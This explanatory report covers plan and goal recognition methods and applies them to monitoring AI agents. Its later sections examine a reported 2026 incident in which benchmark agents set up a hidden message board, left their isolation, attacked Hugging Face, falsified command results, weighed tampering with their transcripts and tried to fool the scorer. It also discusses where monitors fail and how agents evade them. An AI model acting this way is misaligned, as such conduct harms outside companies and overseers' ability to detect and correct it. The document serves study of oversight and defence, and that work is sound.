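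In one experiment, a tolerance of 11 to 15 centimetres separated normal from abnormal paths perfectly, but the problem was easy because the test data were noisy copies of only three paths. A more realistic test used 164 normal paths from a commercial camera system. The program wrongly flagged about 2.4% of them on average. The only abnormal cases were one person who turned back and one who stood still for a long time. The program caught both, but two cases are too few to show how often it would miss a real threat.

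#### Ranking by cost

Testing for suspicious behaviour is difficult for a different reason. Bad plans are rare, so an innocent explanation is nearly always more probable. An observer who considers only likely hypotheses will miss most threats, but considering all the unlikely ones too will produce many false alarms. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka propose ranking hypotheses by their expected harm to the observer, which is the probability of a hypothesis multiplied by the harm if it is true.

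In the airport example, a passenger stops and bends down, and the camera can't show whether she is putting down a suitcase or picking something up. The model gives these hypotheses probabilities of 40% and 60%. The first has a cost of 10 and the second a cost of 0, so the expected costs are 4 and 0. The observer should therefore attend to the less probable hypothesis.

The result depends on the costs the observer chooses. An earlier program for simulated air combat always assumed the worst, for example that a turning opponent was about to fire a missile. Expected cost is meant to let the observer ignore a sufficiently improbable disaster, but this works only if the disaster's cost is finite. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka describe the missile's cost as infinite, which would make even a tiny probability of it outweigh everything else, and they switch to a less deadly example to illustrate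 the method.

They also tested whether small costs could add up to a warning. They simulated 100 drivers who zigzagged between two lanes and 100 who drove safely, and added a cost for each lane change. At the best threshold, the program caught all the dangerous drivers and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones. If only one driver in 1,000 were dangerous, about 9% of the drivers it flagged would be dangerous.

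Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka combine the two tests. Their system first checks whether the behaviour fits anything in a library of harmless and threatening plans. If not, it reports an anomaly. Otherwise it ranks the plans that fit by expected harm and raises an alarm if the highest value passes a threshold. This covers some of the gaps in each test, but a new threatening plan that looks like a harmless one would still go undetected.

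Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's system also assumes that the adversary doesn't know about the observer or doesn't care. An agent that does know can choose behaviour that delays recognition. They mention later work by Lisy and colleagues that treats this as a game, in which the agent chooses its plan and the observer chooses how to look for it. The aim is to find a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own. However, those algorithms leave out how to match observations to plans, which takes up much of the computation in ordinary plan recognition.

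### Changing the environment so that goals show earlier

An observer who controls the environment can make goals harder to keep hidden. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) ask how to change a place so that anyone moving through it efficiently reveals their goal as early as possible. For example, an airport could put up a barrier that separates domestic and international passengers sooner. This works even if passengers know they are being watched, as long as they still want the shortest route.

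To measure the problem, Keren and colleagues introduced worst-case distinctiveness, the most steps an efficient agent can take without revealing its goal. Take a grid of three squares by three. A passenger enters at the middle of the bottom row. Gate 1 is in the top left corner and gate 2 in the top right, and she can move left (L), right (R) or up (U). Each gate is three moves away. Now put a barrier between the entrance and the square directly above it:

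| | Shortest routes to gate 1 | Shortest routes to gate 2 | Longest shared beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | LUU, ULU, UUL | RUU, URU, UUR | UU |
| After | LUU | RUU | None |

The barrier reduces worst-case distinctiveness from 2 to 0, so the passenger's first move now reveals her gate. It doesn't lengthen her route, since both gates are still three moves away. In Keren and colleagues' own airport example, which has a larger grid, a single barrier reduces the value from 4 to 0.

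#### Finding the right change

On a larger map, listing every shortest route would take too long. Keren and colleagues find the longest shared beginning with an ordinary planner:

1. They imagine two agents that start together and have different goals.
2. They give the agents a small discount, $\varepsilon$, for each step they take together.
3. The planner looks for the cheapest pair of routes, so it keeps the agents together for as long as it can.
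4. The number of steps before they separate is the worst-case distinctiveness for those two goals.

The discount must be small enough that a detour is never worthwhile. In the small grid without the barrier, the two routes have a total cost of 6, which falls to $6 - 2\varepsilon$ if they share two steps. If $\varepsilon$ is less than 1/3, the total discount is always less than 1, the cost of one extra move. With more than two goals, the observer repeats the calculation for every pair and takes the largest result.

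Keren and colleagues improve the environment by forbidding actions, without lengthening the shortest route to any goal. Among the sets of actions whose removal reduces worst-case distinctiveness the most, they choose the smallest. They only need to consider actions on the two routes with the longest shared beginning, since forbidding anything else would leave those routes open.

The search often finds no improvement. On four sets of benchmark problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each, it found a useful change in 9% to 47% of problems, depending on the set. The lowest figure was for stacking lettered blocks, where the average improvement was only one step.

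The guarantee also covers only agents that follow an optimal plan, in a place where each action has only one possible outcome and the observer sees everything. Someone who is lost may walk much further before her goal becomes clear. Later studies relax these conditions one at a time. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, by Keren and colleagues, covers agents that are inefficient by mistake or on purpose. *Goal recognition design with nonobservable actions* covers actions that the observer can't see and improves the environment by placing sensors. *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems*, by Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh (2017), covers actions with uncertain outcomes.

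### Behaviour that makes a goal clear

An agent that knows it is watched may also want the observer to understand it. A robot working beside a person can prevent collisions and delays by showing early which object it is about to pick up. In Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to*, a robot's hand bends away from a red object to show that it is reaching for the green one.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two properties of motion. Motion is predictable if an observer who knows the goal would expect it, so $P(O \mid G)$ is high. It is legible if an observer can quickly infer the goal from it, so $P(G \mid O)$ is high early in the motion.

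Invented numbers show how the two can conflict. The robot wants the green object, and the observer initially thinks that either object is equally likely:

| Start of the motion | Probability if the goal is green | Probability if the goal is red | Observer's belief in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly straight | 0.60 | 0.50 | 55% |
| Bent away from red | 0.20 | 0.02 | 91% |

The straight reach is three times as predictable, but it barely distinguishes the two goals. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues supported the claim that predictability and legibility can conflict.

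A robot can make its goal clearer by exaggerating its motion, but only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) describe a program that bends a robot's path to make its goal easier to recognise, with a limit on how far the path may depart from what people expect. They tested the motions on people with no experience of the robot. Exaggeration made the motions significantly more legible within the limit, but beyond it people found them confusing and were significantly less confident that they knew the robot's goal.

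An observer who compared only the two goals would instead become more certain of green the further the hand bent away from red. One explanation is that people also consider other possibilities, such as a third goal or a malfunction.

The observer's position matters too. Someone watching from above can easily see the robot's hand swing out to one side, but someone standing beside the robot may hardly notice, because the hand seems to move mostly towards or away from her. So to make its goal clear, the robot has to take into account what the observer can see.

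## What can these methods contribute to monitoring AI agents?

An AI agent today is usually a large language model that can run commands, read the results and decide what to do next, sometimes for days. Someone monitoring it may be able to see every command, every message and the reasoning that the model writes before it acts, which is far more than Overseer could see. But they seldom have the advantages of Overseer's operators, who had usually written the team's plans themselves, knew which programs belonged to the team and could trust their messages.

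| What the earlier methods assume | What AI agents may do | What can still help |
|---|---|---|
| A library of the agents' plans | Invent plans that nobody has listed | Landmarks and tests for unusual behaviour |
| Agents with correct beliefs | Act on a mistaken idea of their situation | Recognising plans from the agent's point of view |
| A fixed list of team members | Find and join one another during a run | Tracing who acted on whose messages |
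| Truthful messages | Impersonate one another or falsify records | Bayes' rule, with a second record as a check |

An attack by AI agents in July 2026 involved all four difficulties.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified security flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But they all installed software from the same internal service, and some discovered that they could leave notes there. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

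Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They had the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

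The investigators used keyword searches, labels assigned by a language model and their own reading. They did not run any of the recognisers from earlier sections, so the incident can illustrate where those methods might help but doesn't test them.

### Who took part

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators traced messages back to their senders, they found that these transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity (roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate). An observer who keeps only the records that match a suspected attack may therefore miss most of the participants.

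OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the board's location and found 1,196. To check the enlarged collection, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and identified the likely sender of 99. If the transcripts had covered less than 95% of the messages, the chance of identifying at least 99 would have been less than one in twenty.

The figure of 700 attackers is less certain. It comes from a language model that read every transcript and flagged any agent that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly intended to help, such as looking for exposed passwords. The investigators give no error rate for this count, but their other searches made mistakes in both directions:

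- A search for agents that considered alerting a human flagged ten cases, of which only three to six were real.
- An early search for deception missed agents that had falsified the results of their own commands. A later search found this in at least 96 transcripts but still missed a case by the agent that had started the board.
- The share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts was at least 20% under a strict definition and about 50% under looser ones.

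Still, these errors are unlikely to change the conclusion that hundreds of agents took part. By the afternoon of 11 July, the attack accounted for about 60% of the messages and files on the board.

An observer could also have estimated in advance which agents were most likely to join. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI notes that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An observer using Bayes' rule should have assigned a higher prior probability to an agent looking for a way to cheat when its task was difficult.

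### What the agents wanted

An observer usually knows what an AI agent's operator asked it to do, and so has a strong prior about the agent's goal. That prior was misleading in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The agents seem to have been aiming for a passing score, whether or not they earned it in the intended way.

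Investigators disagreed about how attacking Hugging Face was supposed to help the agents. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's technical report similarly says that they tried to cheat by finding solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

The agents' earlier behaviour supports the second account. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. An agent that only wanted the flag could have submitted it and stopped, but many spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag.

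As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the flag. This is the kind of case Pollack had in mind when she objected to observers who attribute their own beliefs to the agent. An observer who knew how the scoring worked, and assumed the agents knew too, would have thought their efforts pointless. Here observers didn't have to guess what the agents believed, because the agents discussed it on the board.

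To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had a language model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
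| Exploration without a specific aim | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two motives. The same theft could serve both, since a record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution and show how the scorer had judged it. When the language model had to assign each agent one main motive, it assigned understanding the scorer to about 60 and finding solutions or records to about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and consider the two motives hard to separate. The evidence therefore favours their account over OpenAI's, but a large minority of agents may have mainly wanted answers.

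Exploration is a problem for methods that compare the costs of plans. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful. A recogniser with a list of specific goals would have had to assign one of those goals to each of these agents.

Agents also took risks for one another. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own attempt at the task but would help the others learn about the scorer. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early for this purpose. An observer who assumed each agent wanted only its own passing score would have found this hard to explain. But the agent had already seen its flag by a forbidden route and expected to fail anyway, so it gave up less than its remaining budget suggests.

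According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. The methods in this report address only what an agent wants. Investigators also need evidence about the agent's training to explain how it came to have those goals.

### Written reasoning as evidence

An agent's written reasoning can reveal beliefs and goals that would be very hard to infer from its actions. The observer can treat this reasoning as another observation and estimate how likely the agent would be to write it under each goal. That estimate depends on whether the agent is writing for an audience.

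In this incident, the agents seem to have worried about the record of their actions but not about their reasoning. One wondered whether it could manipulate the evidence in its transcript, and added, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" A search for agents that had altered their reasoning to fool the scorer found none. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' reasoning. The observer could therefore treat the reasoning much like a keyhole observation, but needed the methods used with hostile agents to interpret the record of actions.

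The reasoning also helped expose false records. In one transcript, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". The agent then noted in its reasoning that the forgery had worked. The investigators found falsified results in about 7% of the transcripts, all obvious, small-scale tests. They can't rule out that they missed subtler cases.

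OpenAI, by contrast, states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but the falsified results did appear in the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. An observer therefore needs to know how a log was made before relying on it.

An agent's reasoning is weaker evidence of what it will do later. One agent proposed leaving behind scripts that would report on the scorer after a run ended. It prepared one for its own run, but decided the risk was too great and deleted it minutes before submitting. An observer relying on its earlier reasoning would have wrongly predicted that it would leave the script in place.

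Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was right, but they usually continued anyway. At least one agent refused to take part after recognising the activity as malicious. A statement such as "this is out of scope" is therefore good evidence that an agent knows the limits of its task, but much weaker evidence that it will respect them.

An observer also has to read all this text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although other copies had taken part in the attack. The copies that read the transcripts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For instance, one agent submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the copy that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators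 found no sign that the model lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. Using a different model as a second reader would reduce the risk that the observer shares the observed agent's blind spots.

### When agreement is the warning

OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official collaboration tool. An observer can look for disagreement in such a team, as Kaminka and Tambe did with the helicopters. If a helper is still working on a task that the lead agent has cancelled, something has gone wrong.

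The ExploitGym agents were supposed to work separately, so agreement among them was the warning sign. The theorems about disagreement apply in reverse to agents like these, but an observer may still be able to detect the problem without identifying the plan. If she sees one supposedly isolated agent send a message to another, she knows the isolation has failed, even if she can't understand the message.

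An observer who only counts unauthorised messages can still miss a rise in serious cases. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

#### Why similar behaviour is weak evidence

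An observer who has no messages to read might look for agents that behave alike, but this may not mean they are coordinating, because copies of the same model with the same instructions will often choose the same plan independently.

Suppose two agents use the same unusual trick, and assume for illustration that the probability of both using it is 0.9 if they are coordinating. Without coordination, the probability is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ if they are unrelated systems that each have an invented 5% chance of thinking of the trick alone, and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ if they are copies of one model that each have an invented 80% chance.

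| The two agents | Likelihood ratio for coordination | Probability of coordination, from prior odds of 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated systems | 360 | 78% |
| Copies with the same prompt | 1.4 | 1.4% |

The observer can estimate the 80% figure by running copies that can't communicate and counting how often they use the trick. Without this comparison, she can't tell how much of the similarity comes from the shared model.

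Agents in the incident sometimes acted alike without coordinating. Wijk and colleagues believe that two agents independently invented personal mailboxes on the board, about five hours apart. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had been using a different one for about five hours. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators think an outside process is a more likely explanation than a collective decision.

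The opposite mistake is also possible. When other agents began posting on the main board, the agent that had started the posting concluded that they had all discovered messaging at the same time, though its own message had helped inspire them.

A shared model can also make real coordination harder to notice. Agents often understood very short messages that seemed to lack essential context. The investigators suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Such agents may need to say less to one another, which leaves an observer less to overhear.

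#### Evidence that information has passed between agents

Behaviour that depends on another agent's message is stronger evidence of coordination. One agent looked at another's mailbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention, and made one for itself a few minutes later. Another agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after a third agent vetoed it. An observer can conclude that these agents influenced one another without knowing their ultimate goals.

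Some agents also behaved as the theory of joint intentions predicts. According to Levesque and colleagues, an agent that finds a shared goal impossible should let its teammates know. One agent found that a stolen login no longer worked and posted on the board that this line of work could not continue. The message fits the theory, but it doesn't establish that the agents had the mutual beliefs the theory requires.

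### Overhearing without a plan hierarchy

The agents on the board had no plan hierarchy like the one Overseer relied on, but they developed conventions that made many messages easy to sort. The investigators used simple text patterns to identify 19,261 questions or requests, 6,716 results and 3,810 messages for coordinating work, such as instructions to stop or wait. An observer could use these categories to match questions with answers, much as Gutnik and Kaminka followed conversations between agents whose plans they didn't know.

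An observer would have to keep updating her list of message types. The first personal mailbox appeared a day after the board did, and by 13 July agents were cryptographically signing important messages, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. A signature can help an observer work out which messages came from the same agent, but not whether the messages are true.

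The agents themselves drew conclusions from silence, as Overseer did. One volunteered for an experiment that might crash its system and promised to report the result. When no report came, the others first suspected and then declared that the damage was permanent, and warned everyone not to repeat the test. The volunteer's transcript does end right after the experiment. The inference was reasonable because the agent had promised a message; without that promise, it might have been silent because it had nothing to say.

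An observer who could follow only a few agents would have done well to choose those that assigned work. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. But its share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. An observer who kept following the agents chosen on the first day would have been watching the wrong ones when the attack began.

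### Recognising the danger in time

Human responders noticed the agents' communication before the attack. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. According to OpenAI, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an earlier message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings during this period and failed to act on them. The responders had correctly identified what the agents were doing, but they also needed to judge how much harm it might lead to. Ranking hypotheses by expected harm is meant to help with that judgment.

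Landmarks could have provided another warning. Every plan to attack an outside company from an isolated system includes getting out of that system, so an observer can watch for that step without knowing the rest of the plan. Agents reached the public internet on 8 July, three days before they broke into Hugging Face. However, agents may also seek outside access for harmless goals, as they did in May, when their training tasks depended on missing files.

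Tests for unusual behaviour need a reliable record of normal behaviour. The investigators estimated that ordinary use produced less than 5% of the non-message entries in the part of the software service that held the board. A program that had learned from that record would have treated misuse as normal.

An observer who controls the environment can avoid some of these problems. OpenAI says it is adding tripwires based on deception. One example would be a fake password that no assigned task requires. No legitimate plan includes using it, so the observer can treat its use as a warning without needing a library of harmful plans. As in goal recognition design, adding the password makes harmful and harmless plans diverge at a step the observer can see.

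OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own assessment of an incident it had already studied, and OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate with it. That rate matters because OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

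Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones each week. In a week when nothing is wrong, it flags 200. If 1,200 agents start working together and the monitor catches 90% of them, the total rises to nearly 1,300. The observer might not be able to tell whether any single alert is correct, but she would easily notice the increase. She would still have to rule out an innocent common cause, such as a badly worded prompt that makes a thousand copies of the same model trigger the monitor at once.
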